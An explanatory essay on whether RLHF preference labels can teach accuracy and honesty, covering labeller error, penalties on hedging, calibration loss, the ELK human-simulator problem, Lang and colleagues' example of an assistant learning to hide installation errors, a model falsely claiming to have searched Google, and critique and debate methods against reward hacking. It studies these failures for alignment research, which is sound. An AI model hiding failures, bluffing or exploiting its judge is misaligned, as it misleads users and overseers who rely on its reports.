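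Some of the original findings are less affected. The human evaluators had the passage, and they accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, test the second preference model or retrain the programming model. They found that the code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which could have encouraged dense code, though they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the reward in that task was an automatic check, so the result is evidence about weak tests and only indirectly about preference labels.

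Their own experiment supports a more hopeful view of preference training. A preference model with access to the evidence made an assistant more accurate. Hurried labellers might not do the same, because a preference model can process the whole passage every time it scores an answer, while a person with three minutes has to skim.

### Experts, longer checks and better questions

Developers could hire labelers who know more. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines how much this changes the labels, using a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers. When the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These were probably the easier pairs, so the groups likely disagreed more often across the whole dataset. They also disagreed about as often when the answers came from models of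 very different quality as when the models were closely matched.

The dataset doesn't show whether the experts were right in these cases, because it records only which answer people preferred. The two experts also disagreed with each other on half of all the pairs. Expertise can't improve accuracy much if experts answer the same broad question as everyone else. A pharmacist might notice that an answer gives a slightly outdated dose and still prefer it because it explains the side effects better.

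These differences are easy to miss. The crowdworkers' and experts' labels put the six models in the dataset in the same order, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. But a preference model learns from individual pairs. Jha suspects it would inherit the differences but did not train one to test this. Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about four to seven percentage points. If this holds more widely, developers who replace human labels with AI feedback may get judgments closer to a crowdworker's than an expert's.

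Some recent projects change what labellers are asked as well as who does the labelling. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of preference models for systems that handle both images and text, experts judged correctness and preference separately. If only one answer was correct, it won. The experts' preference decided the result only when both answers were correct or both were wrong. This stops an attractive style from outweighing an error that the expert has noticed. However, the researchers found it hard to get experts to agree about correctness and told them to concentrate on major errors.

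*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an even more direct approach. Labellers with science or engineering degrees saw a reference answer next to the two responses and had to consider correctness first. They could use length, fluency and politeness only to break ties, and could report that both responses were bad or that they couldn't judge. This approach makes accuracy much easier to judge, but it works only where someone already has the right answer, and a developer who has it can often check responses against it automatically.

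Expert time is expensive. The experts for *Multimodal RewardBench* earned $250 an hour, so ten minutes of checking would cost about $42. Lambert estimates that an ordinary human label costs $1 to $10 or more. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), seven practitioners regarded experts as the gold standard but said that cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

People who have more time don't always use it, either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data. When they had to correct every label they marked as wrong, they accepted more of the system's mistakes but also rejected fewer correct labels, so their overall accuracy rose slightly, from 66% to 68%. A developer who asks labellers to justify every objection may therefore get fewer objections and miss some valid ones. The study also found that people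 who liked AI less caught more errors.

Hosking and colleagues and Wen and colleagues studied models much weaker than today's, so their error rates are out of date. The more recent evidence doesn't show that the gap between convincing and correct answers has closed. Chandna and colleagues narrowed it on the reading task by supplying the missing evidence, but that task has answers any patient reader can find. As models improve, they should make fewer mistakes that a labeller can catch in three minutes, and a larger share of the remaining ones will take an expert or a long search to find. Few labellers will notice those mistakes, and the rest will mostly reward whatever makes an answer sound right.

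## Can preference labels teach honesty and other things an output does not show?

A labeller with enough time and the right expertise can find out whether an answer is true, but she may still be unable to tell whether it is honest. If an assistant writes that a landlord has 14 days to repair the heating, she can look up the law to check the deadline. She can't check the answer's honesty that way, because it depends on whether the answer matches what the model represents as true.

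Two models could both write this sentence for different reasons. One learned the 14-day deadline from its training text. The other learned a 30-day deadline but writes 14 because labellers rewarded good news. A labeller who sees only the sentence has to treat the two models alike. So does the preference model, because its score $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the answer. Labels can therefore reward honesty only indirectly, by rewarding sentences that honest models write more often than dishonest ones.

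*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a fairly strict test for the clearest failures of honesty. The model has to understand the question, its answer has to be unambiguously wrong, and it has to have the knowledge to answer correctly. The best evidence that a model has that knowledge is that it correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened. An assistant would meet these conditions if it told the tenant that it had emailed her landlord, but planned its next steps on the assumption that it hadn't.

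The test deliberately leaves out borderline cases. Honesty in this narrow sense isn't vague, so the difficulty for preference labels comes from what labellers can't see.

### A polished answer and an admission of ignorance

Bai and colleagues' preference model picked the better answer in 86% of test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research group had reported that people averaged 75%. But in all three of its confident mistakes, the model chose a polished, misleading answer over an admission of ignorance.

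In the worst of them, the electoral college example, a user asks how a US presidential election works. In the better answer, the assistant apologises, admits that it doesn't know and suggests Google. The preference model strongly favoured the worse answer, in which the assistant claims to have searched Google and found an explanation on a government website. It then says that each state gets as many electors as it has members of the House of Representatives, that there are 270 electors in all, and that a candidate needs at least 250 of them. In fact, each state gets two more electors for its senators, there are 538 in all, and a candidate needs 270.

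A labeller could correct the numbers with an encyclopedia. The claim about Google is harder to check because it describes what the assistant did before answering, and the text looks the same whether or not the assistant ran a search.

Whether "I don't know" is honest also depends on who writes it. A model that could describe the electoral college correctly would be dishonest if it claimed ignorance. People wrote both answers in this example, so neither shows what a model represented as true. The comparison can show that a preference model scores the less honest-looking answer higher, but high accuracy on such comparisons wouldn't show that an assistant trained on the preference model's scores is honest.

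Askell and colleagues worry that a model could seem honest by imitating its training data, and might, for instance, imply that it can book a flight when it can't. A model can also imitate humility. If developers simply rewarded admissions of ignorance, the model could learn to claim ignorance about questions it can answer.

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Labels could still discourage bluffing if labellers punished bad guesses often enough. Suppose an assistant can either guess the dose of a painkiller or write "I don't know", and labellers choose "I don't know" only when they catch an error. If the guess has a probability $p$ of being right and labellers catch a share $c$ of errors, the guess wins this share of comparisons:

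$$1 - c(1-p)$$

With $c$ at 30%, a guess with a 50% chance of being right wins 85% of the time. Even a guess that is certain to be wrong wins 70% of the time, so guessing usually beats admitting ignorance, however likely the guess is to be wrong.

Training then magnifies the lead that guessing has over admitting ignorance. If the assistant starts by doing each half the time and the penalty for changing its behavior is weak ($\beta=0.1$), after training it will admit ignorance about once in 34 million answers when its guess has an even chance of being right, and about once in 4,800 when its guess is always wrong.

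More careful labellers improve matters, but only up to a point.

| Errors that labellers catch | How often a 50% guess wins | When "I don't know" usually wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | Never |
| 60% | 70% | The guess is less than 17% likely to be right |
| 80% | 60% | The guess is less than 38% likely to be right |
| 100% | 50% | The guess is less than 50% likely to be right |

Even if labellers caught every error, their labels would still teach the assistant to guess whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. That standard is reasonable for quiz questions but terrible for medication doses, where a wrong answer is far worse than no answer. The label records only which response the labeller preferred, not how much worse the other one was.

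A developer could reverse the instruction and tell labellers to choose "I don't know" over any answer they can't confirm. But if they can confirm only 30% of correct answers, they will reject the other 70%. The assistant would then learn to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer correctly, which is also dishonest.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because some labellers will choose an answer that admits uncertainty over one they only suspect is wrong. How many do so depends on their instructions and on how the assistant expresses its uncertainty.

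Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, create a similar incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten of them and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a rubric that may score an admission of ignorance below an answer with invented facts. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so always guessing gives the highest expected score.

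Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be. If the threshold is $t$, each wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, and a guess earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right therefore loses one point on average, so the model scores better by abstaining.

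Benchmark makers can apply this penalty because they have the answers. Preference labellers often don't, and an ordinary label can't record the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues' argument is about benchmarks, not preference labels, and they credit RLHF with reducing some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. But benchmarks and preference labels can both encourage an assistant to guess rather than admit uncertainty. Even if a developer persuaded labellers to reward candour, the candid assistant would still score lower on most of these tests.

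### How people and preference models treat doubt

An assistant that is unsure can still answer and state its doubt, as in "I think it's every six hours, but I'm not sure." *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four datasets used to train an open preference model and found hedges of this kind in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the labels slightly disfavored doubt but did not favor confidence.

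The preference model penalised doubt much more heavily. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings such as "The answer is", 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings predicts that labellers would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. That figure is probably too extreme, because the researchers scored openings with no answer after them, which are very different from what labellers had compared.

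Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a better test with complete answers. They took answers to questions from four benchmarks and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them. A preference model that can tell right from wrong should rank the four possible combinations in this order:

1. a correct answer stated directly;
2. a correct answer with a hedge;
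3. a wrong answer with a hedge;
4. a wrong answer stated directly.

All five preference models in the study significantly favoured wrong answers stated directly over the same wrong answers hedged. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. One of the five was the model from the 2024 study. The other four were newer, and one of them led a standard leaderboard for preference models, so the problem is not limited to early systems.

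When an assistant learns to drop its hedges, people also interpret its claims differently. In an experiment from *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw hard trivia questions and only the opening words of an AI's answers. They chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time after a confident opening, and just as often after a plain one. After a hedged opening, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. People evidently read a plain statement as a sign of certainty.

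The researchers then had other groups of 25 play 50 rounds in which they saw whole answers and learned whether relying on them had been a mistake. People whose assistant's confidence always matched its accuracy made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group's assistant sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and this group made the right choice only 86% of the time in the rounds where the assistant's confidence was reliable. People whose assistant had been too modest five times recovered almost completely, to 98%. The groups were small and the researchers removed the weakest performers. Still, the result suggests that bluffing does more lasting damage than excessive modesty, though labellers who judge one answer at a time never see that damage.

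### Calibration before and after post-training

A model also expresses confidence through the probabilities it gives to possible answers. In base models, which have had only the first stage of training, these probabilities tend to be fairly well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues explain that if a model gave its likely outputs too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its training loss, so training tends to remove the error. RLHF does not correct miscalibration in this way. Suppose a calibrated model gives "every six hours" a probability of 60% and "every four hours" 40%, and the preference model scores the first answer 0.3 points higher, which corresponds to a 57% chance that a labeller picks it. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives "every six hours" 97% of the time, although that answer is no more likely to be true than before.

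OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern in newer open models, using 22,267 factual questions. It measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's probabilities and how often it is right.

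| Model | Calibration error before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 |

The base models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors across all the questions. They usually gave their wrong answers a low probability. After post-training, the models gave probabilities of 95% or more to invented answers about obscure people and things.

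These figures don't show how much of the damage came from preference labels, because they compare a base model with one that has been through all of post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the conversational format. It cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user. Who gives the answer doesn't change whether it is true, so the two levels of confidence can't both be right.

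*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this bias as a basic cause of miscalibration and proposes a way to reduce it without retraining. If the method works, models must retain some information about how likely an answer is to be right after post-training.

Poor calibration in a model's probabilities is also not quite the same as dishonesty. Users see an assistant's sentences rather than its probabilities, and an assistant with distorted probabilities could in principle still write "I'm about 60% sure" when that is right. In practice, the confidence that assistants state also tends to be too high. One suggested reason is that models imitate how people express uncertainty.

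### Two reporters that give the same answers

Christiano and colleagues show why training may not produce an honest model even if developers avoid all these problems by asking only questions that labellers can answer with certainty and rewarding only correct answers.

Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the sequence whose footage they would like best. Some sequences replace the diamond with a convincing fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict this footage correctly, the system must represent the theft somewhere in its internal state. The researchers therefore want to train an extra part, the reporter, that reads the internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still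 in the room?"

The obvious approach is to train the reporter on simple break-ins where anyone can tell what happened, and hope that it answers honestly about complicated ones. But two very different reporters would do well in this training. One, the direct translator, converts the system's representation of the room into an answer. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

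| What happens | Label for "Is the diamond still in the room?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly carries it off | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a fake, and the labeller misses a visible clue | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thief swaps it for a fake that no person could detect | No reliable label | No | Yes |

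In the first two rows the reporters give identical answers, so they have the same loss, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't separate them. The third row is worse, because the human simulator reproduces the labeller's mistake and gets the lower loss. Careful checking of the labels could remove this advantage, but it would only make the losses equal again. The difference between the reporters matters most in the last row, where developers have no reliable labels.

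Training would find whichever reporter is easier for a neural network to learn. Christiano and colleagues think this could plausibly be the honest one, since the system has already worked out what is going on and may only need to put it into words. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum reply to their report, adds that predicting people's beliefs is harder than it sounds, because the model still has to learn to reason as they do. But the reply also says that direct translation could be much more complex, and that human biases in the labels make imitation more likely. Translation would be hardest if the system's concepts were very different from ours.

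Developers could try to collect labels that reward only the direct translator. For instance, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulated those people would give wrong answers. But one that simulated a more thorough person, who checks for every trick people can think of, would fit the new labels. It would still miss a theft that relied on physics no person understands.

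The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes an attempt to favour honesty without new labels, by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. A dishonest reporter could also earn this reward by listing the situations a person would consider possible and using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among them.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. This is a sensible standard for a safety guarantee, but their argument doesn't show how likely a trained model is to become a human simulator. It does show that a model can answer perfectly on questions people can judge and dishonestly on the rest. For example, an assistant that is right about every drug interaction a pharmacist can check might be reporting its best estimate or what a pharmacist would believe, and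 the labels are consistent with both.

### Actions that labellers do not see

Assistants increasingly run commands and use websites, and a labeller may see only a log or a final message. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF teaches in this situation. Their assumptions are mostly generous to the labeller:

- She has fixed values and sees a log, and the same events always produce the same log.
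- She forms a belief about what happened, and tends to choose the log that she expects to reflect the better outcome, following the Bradley–Terry formula.
- Developers have unlimited comparisons, but train as if she had seen everything.

Training then values events by how good their logs look. Write $J$ for the true average value of a policy's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for the average value the labeller would infer from the logs. The difference between them is

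$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=E^{+}-E^{-}$$

where $E^{+}$ is the average amount by which she overestimates the policy's behaviour, and $E^{-}$ the average amount by which she underestimates it.

If the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are each not best by the other's standard, the one that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $E^{+}-E^{-}$ must be larger. Lang and colleagues' theorem is that it must therefore have a larger $E^{+}$, a smaller $E^{-}$, or both. They call the first failure deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better while the labeller overestimates it more. They call the second overjustification, because the policy does less good while the labeller underestimates it less.

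In the paper's main example, an assistant tries to install a piece of software and can add a command that hides error messages. The log shows a successful installation whether or not the assistant adds that command. If the log is empty, the labeller can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 6, not trying is worth 0, an open failure is worth −4 and a hidden one −5, and that half of all attempts succeed. Trying openly is the best policy, with a true average value of 1, compared with 0.5 for trying and hiding any errors. If the labeller thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure, she values it at −0.5. Trying and hiding any errors then appears to her to be worth 2.75 on average, while trying openly still appears to be worth 1. Training on her labels therefore teaches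 the assistant to hide its errors, unless she thinks the chance that an empty log conceals a failure is above 80%.

Making labellers more suspicious doesn't solve the problem in general, because it can cause overjustification, in which the assistant does too much to prove that it did the work. In another example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and a labeller who suspects that the assistant did nothing will reward it for printing pages of detail that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends an hour-long meeting proving how hard she worked last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

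"Deceptive" here describes a result, whether or not the assistant intends to deceive. The theorem assumes that training is perfect and that the labeller's suspicions stay the same whatever the assistant learns to do. If people started checking empty logs, the incentive would change.

Developers might also correct for what the labeller couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations with a labeller whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three of the four, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Even with the correction, developers can't always tell which outcome the labeller wants, because two outcomes with the same log always get the same label. Developers can learn from the labels at most the average value she places on those outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks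 each one is.

The analysis assumes that the log depends only on what happened. If the assistant writes its own summary of its work, the labeller has even less evidence to use, because she can't judge anything else unless the assistant is honest.

### Does honesty carry over from cases people can check?

Labels may not need to cover everything an assistant might hide. An assistant that learns to tell the truth about arithmetic, geography and visible errors may learn a general habit of reporting what it internally represents as true. Bai and colleagues linked their assistants' gains on a test of common misconceptions to the instruction that lying isn't helpful.

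That result is encouraging about accuracy, but it doesn't distinguish between the two reporters, because an assistant that simulated a well-informed person would also avoid common misconceptions. A better test needs questions that the people who supply the labels would get wrong, but whose answers the experimenters know and the model represents correctly. An assistant that still answered correctly would be behaving like the direct translator.

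*The Alignment Paradox* provides some indirect evidence that honesty does not spread by default. On obscure questions, the base models assigned low probabilities to their answers, which was a usable sign of ignorance. If post-training had taught a general habit of honesty, we would expect the assistants to keep those low probabilities or say they were unsure. Instead, they assigned invented answers probabilities close to 1. But the study tested ordinary post-training, which mostly doesn't aim at calibration, so a developer who trained for it directly might do better.

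Another reply is that developers needn't rely on what an assistant writes if they can read its internal state. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, contain information about whether its answers are right and how uncertain it is.

Fein and colleagues' study of hedging includes a recent test of a related idea, on preference models. They recorded a model's activations for many answers with and without a hedge. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction $p$ (scaled to length one) that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations $h$ before the model calculated its score:

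$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

This significantly reduced the bias against hedges in all five models. The models also now favoured direct answers when they could already identify the correct answer, and hedged answers when they couldn't. The preference models' activations evidently contained some information about their own reliability, which the bias against hedging had masked.

An honest assistant should express its own uncertainty, but a corrected preference model could reward it for expressing the preference model's uncertainty instead. If the assistant had good grounds for an answer that the preference model couldn't assess, it would be rewarded for pretending to be unsure. The correction worked for hedging, answer length and the order of answers, but sycophancy was hard to correct, probably because no single direction captures the difference between flattery and justified agreement.

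Hedging is fairly easy to find in this way, because researchers can add or remove a phrase and know what they changed. To find a direction for "the model represents this as true", they would need examples of true and false statements, usually labeled by people. A direction that tracks what people believe would fit those examples just as well as one that tracks what the model represents as true. The reporter in the vault example also reads the system's internal state, and it can still become a human simulator.

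To distinguish the two, researchers need some examples where the truth differs from what a person would believe. Lang and colleagues suggest getting them by combining many cheap labels from people who see only the log with a few expensive ones from people who see everything that happened.

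## What can supervise goals that labellers cannot judge unaided?

When labellers can't tell whether an answer is true or honest, developers can help them judge it or train the assistant on something other than their preferences. Christiano mentions both options in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he says that people might get better tools for judging answers, or that a model trained on questions with reliable feedback might also answer other questions correctly. Most methods tried so far aim at accuracy, but rewards for calibration and OpenAI's "confessions" aim more directly at honesty.

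### A separate question for each rule

A labeller who compares two whole answers may overlook a fault because nobody asked her about it. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions. The researchers divided helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness into 23 short rules. A labeller saw one rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the chatbot break it, and then recorded whether it had. In a separate task, labellers picked the best of several replies as usual.

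Labellers agreed more when they judged conversations against specific rules about harm than when they judged the same conversations against one general rule. Their agreement was 0.53 with the specific rules and 0.37 with the general one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that checked each rule separately was also better at detecting violations than one that gave a single verdict. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the single-verdict model.

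Rules make a vague word such as "harmful" more precise, but they don't give a labeller medical knowledge. Sparrow's rules on correctness therefore cover falsehoods that anyone can recognise, such as a chatbot's claim to have a body or to have done something in the physical world. Glaese and colleagues chose the word "correct" over "honest" because their methods don't address honesty directly. Rules also don't cover problems their writers didn't foresee. When labellers tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered.

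The researchers consulted a legal expert when they wrote the rules on legal, financial and medical advice. This costs much less than hiring experts to label, because the expert helps write a rule once and ordinary labellers apply it many times. It works only if those labellers can recognise a violation. Anyone can see that a chatbot has recommended buying a particular share, but applying a rule against wrong doses would take a pharmacist. Expert labellers make it possible to supervise answers about facts known in their profession, but their expertise does not let them supervise honesty.

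### Answers with quotations

A labeller who doesn't know the right dose of a painkiller can still read a passage from the packet and say whether it supports an assistant's answer. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to find such passages. The model sees web pages as text and issues commands to search, follow a link, scroll or quote an extract as a reference. When it has finished browsing, it writes an answer based on the extracts.

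The model learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations. Labellers then compared pairs of answers with their references, and a preference model learned from about 16,000 of these comparisons. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Labellers preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, a higher share than GPT-3's but lower than people's.

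When a model cites references, labellers can judge whether the sources support an answer instead of whether the answer is true. Nakano and colleagues argue that this is much easier to judge and that labellers agree about it more often. But labellers must then trust that the sources are right and that the model has chosen them fairly. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their training rewards a model for picking whatever references labellers will find convincing. In one case, their system was asked whether making a wish in connection with a dream brings success, and it replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought."

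DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), goes further by guaranteeing that its quotations are real. While the model is quoting, a program restricts its output to exact text from the page. Before choosing between two answers, labellers recorded whether each was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. The best answers passed both tests 80% of the time on short factual questions and 67% of the time on requests for explanations.

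GopherCite could also use the preference model's scores to abstain, writing "I don't know" if the best answer scored below a threshold. Answering only 70% of questions raised the share of answers that passed both tests to more than 90% on the factual questions and more than 80% on the explanations. The preference model's score was a better basis for abstaining than the probability the language model gave its own answer.

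A real quotation can still support a false answer. On TruthfulQA, labellers judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers. The system has to support a true answer with a quotation too, and few people have written that Red Bull doesn't give you wings.

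WebGPT scored much higher on the same benchmark, but in a different evaluation, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Differences in method may still partly explain the gap. Nakano and colleagues instructed labellers to look for trustworthy sources, and WebGPT could combine several extracts, while GopherCite had to rely on a single quotation from whatever pages Google returned.

GopherCite's preference model also received only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so that it would score answers on the same evidence the labellers had. It therefore could not penalise a quotation that the next paragraph contradicted. Catching such a quotation requires looking for evidence against the answer, which another model could do.

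### Critiques from another model

In the simplest version, one model answers a question, a second model says what is wrong with the answer, and a judge, who may be a labeller or a weaker AI model, reads both before deciding. Earlier studies cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also reported flaws that weren't there.

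Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic helped AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. In the comparison condition, a strong model solved the problem and defended its solution to a weaker judge. In the other condition, a critic from the same strong model could agree or disagree with the solution. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

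| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

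In the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training because approving wrong answers teaches the assistant to produce more of them.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two failed pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic to read. It summarised the critic's objection and treated it as evidence. With five pairings, this explanation is only a plausible hypothesis. We would expect the same of labellers, though, because a labeller who accepts every critique is recording the critic's opinion as her own.

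Most of the benefit came from a single critique. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer who only wants better labels could save money by stopping after the first critique.

Labellers may benefit less from help given by the model that wrote the answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who worked with AI systems to judge answers. In one, participants could search the web while assessing long answers from GPT-4, and one group also received structured guidance from GPT-4 on how to research the claims in them. The paper concludes that it isn't easy to meaningfully help people who have already seen an answer from a system they know is usually right.

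A judge can also write a critique before it chooses. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained a judge on human preference labels to give reasons along with its choice. It correctly predicted preferences between pieces of creative writing 72.4% of the time, against 69.4% for an ordinary preference model trained on the same labels. It was hardly better on maths (85.0% against 84.8%) and code (70.1% against 69.4%). The reasons may make the judge's choices easier to inspect, but the training still treats the labellers' choices as correct.

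### Two models arguing before a judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers, and a less capable judge chooses the winner. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If they are, a debater does best by telling the truth, and the judge can reach a correct verdict on a question she couldn't have answered alone.

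*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people in five conditions. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main condition, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time. The researchers also gave the debates to AI judges.

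| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for people who read a debate was statistically significant, but it probably overstates how much debate helps. These people began below the 50% expected from random guessing, so even a debate that left them guessing would have raised their accuracy. People were right 57.6% of the time after a debate and 48.8% after hearing from one adviser, but with around 100 people or fewer per condition, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

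Voting raised accuracy further, but discussion didn't change it much from what it had been just after the debate. Confident judgments were also right more often. In the data Carro and colleagues pooled for this analysis, 75.0% of judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right, compared with 61.3% of judgments overall. A developer could keep only the confident labels, but would have to throw away nearly three-quarters of all the labels.

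Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Claude Sonnet 4 declined by an amount just short of significance, and Gemma-3-4B ended up no better than chance. The two larger models could already answer most of the questions, so a debate could add little. Gemma had more room to improve, but a small model may be unable to check the debaters' claims. Both explanations fit Elasky and colleagues' conditions for a useful critic, though the debate study didn't test them.

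Earlier experiments also had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. It didn't consistently help when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Part of the benefit in the successful experiments may therefore have come from the quotations, which a system like GopherCite could supply without a debate.

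Debate is aimed at accuracy. It relies on a judge being able to recognise a good objection when she reads one, and on at least one debater knowing of the objection and having a reason to raise it. The debaters don't have to be honest, and in this experiment one of them always had to defend a false statement.

### Training with a critic

A model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to fool her, even if she was hard to fool at first. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in favour.

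In the debate version, the model being trained also wrote a critique of the solution, and the judge read the critique before voting. The critic's reward was $1-r$, where $r$ was the solver's reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a third version that trained the model directly on them.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
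| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the known answers. The researchers consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. With the judge alone, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable, but adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. This matters because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked or when to stop training.

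Slower training may explain some of this stability. The debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as high and spent only half of each batch on solutions. These differences could delay when the model learns to exploit the judge, although they are a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Penalising critiques over a set limit (50 to 150 words, depending on the run) fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also discuss a similar experiment by another group, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

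All of this was with an AI judge, so we don't know whether human labellers would hold up as well against a critic trained to convince them.

### Answer keys and tests

If someone already knows the right answer, developers can replace the judge with verifiable rewards, which come from checking a final maths answer against a key or running code on tests. These rewards can train a model to be accurate without relying on labellers to recognise accuracy, but people still have to write good questions, correct keys and thorough tests.

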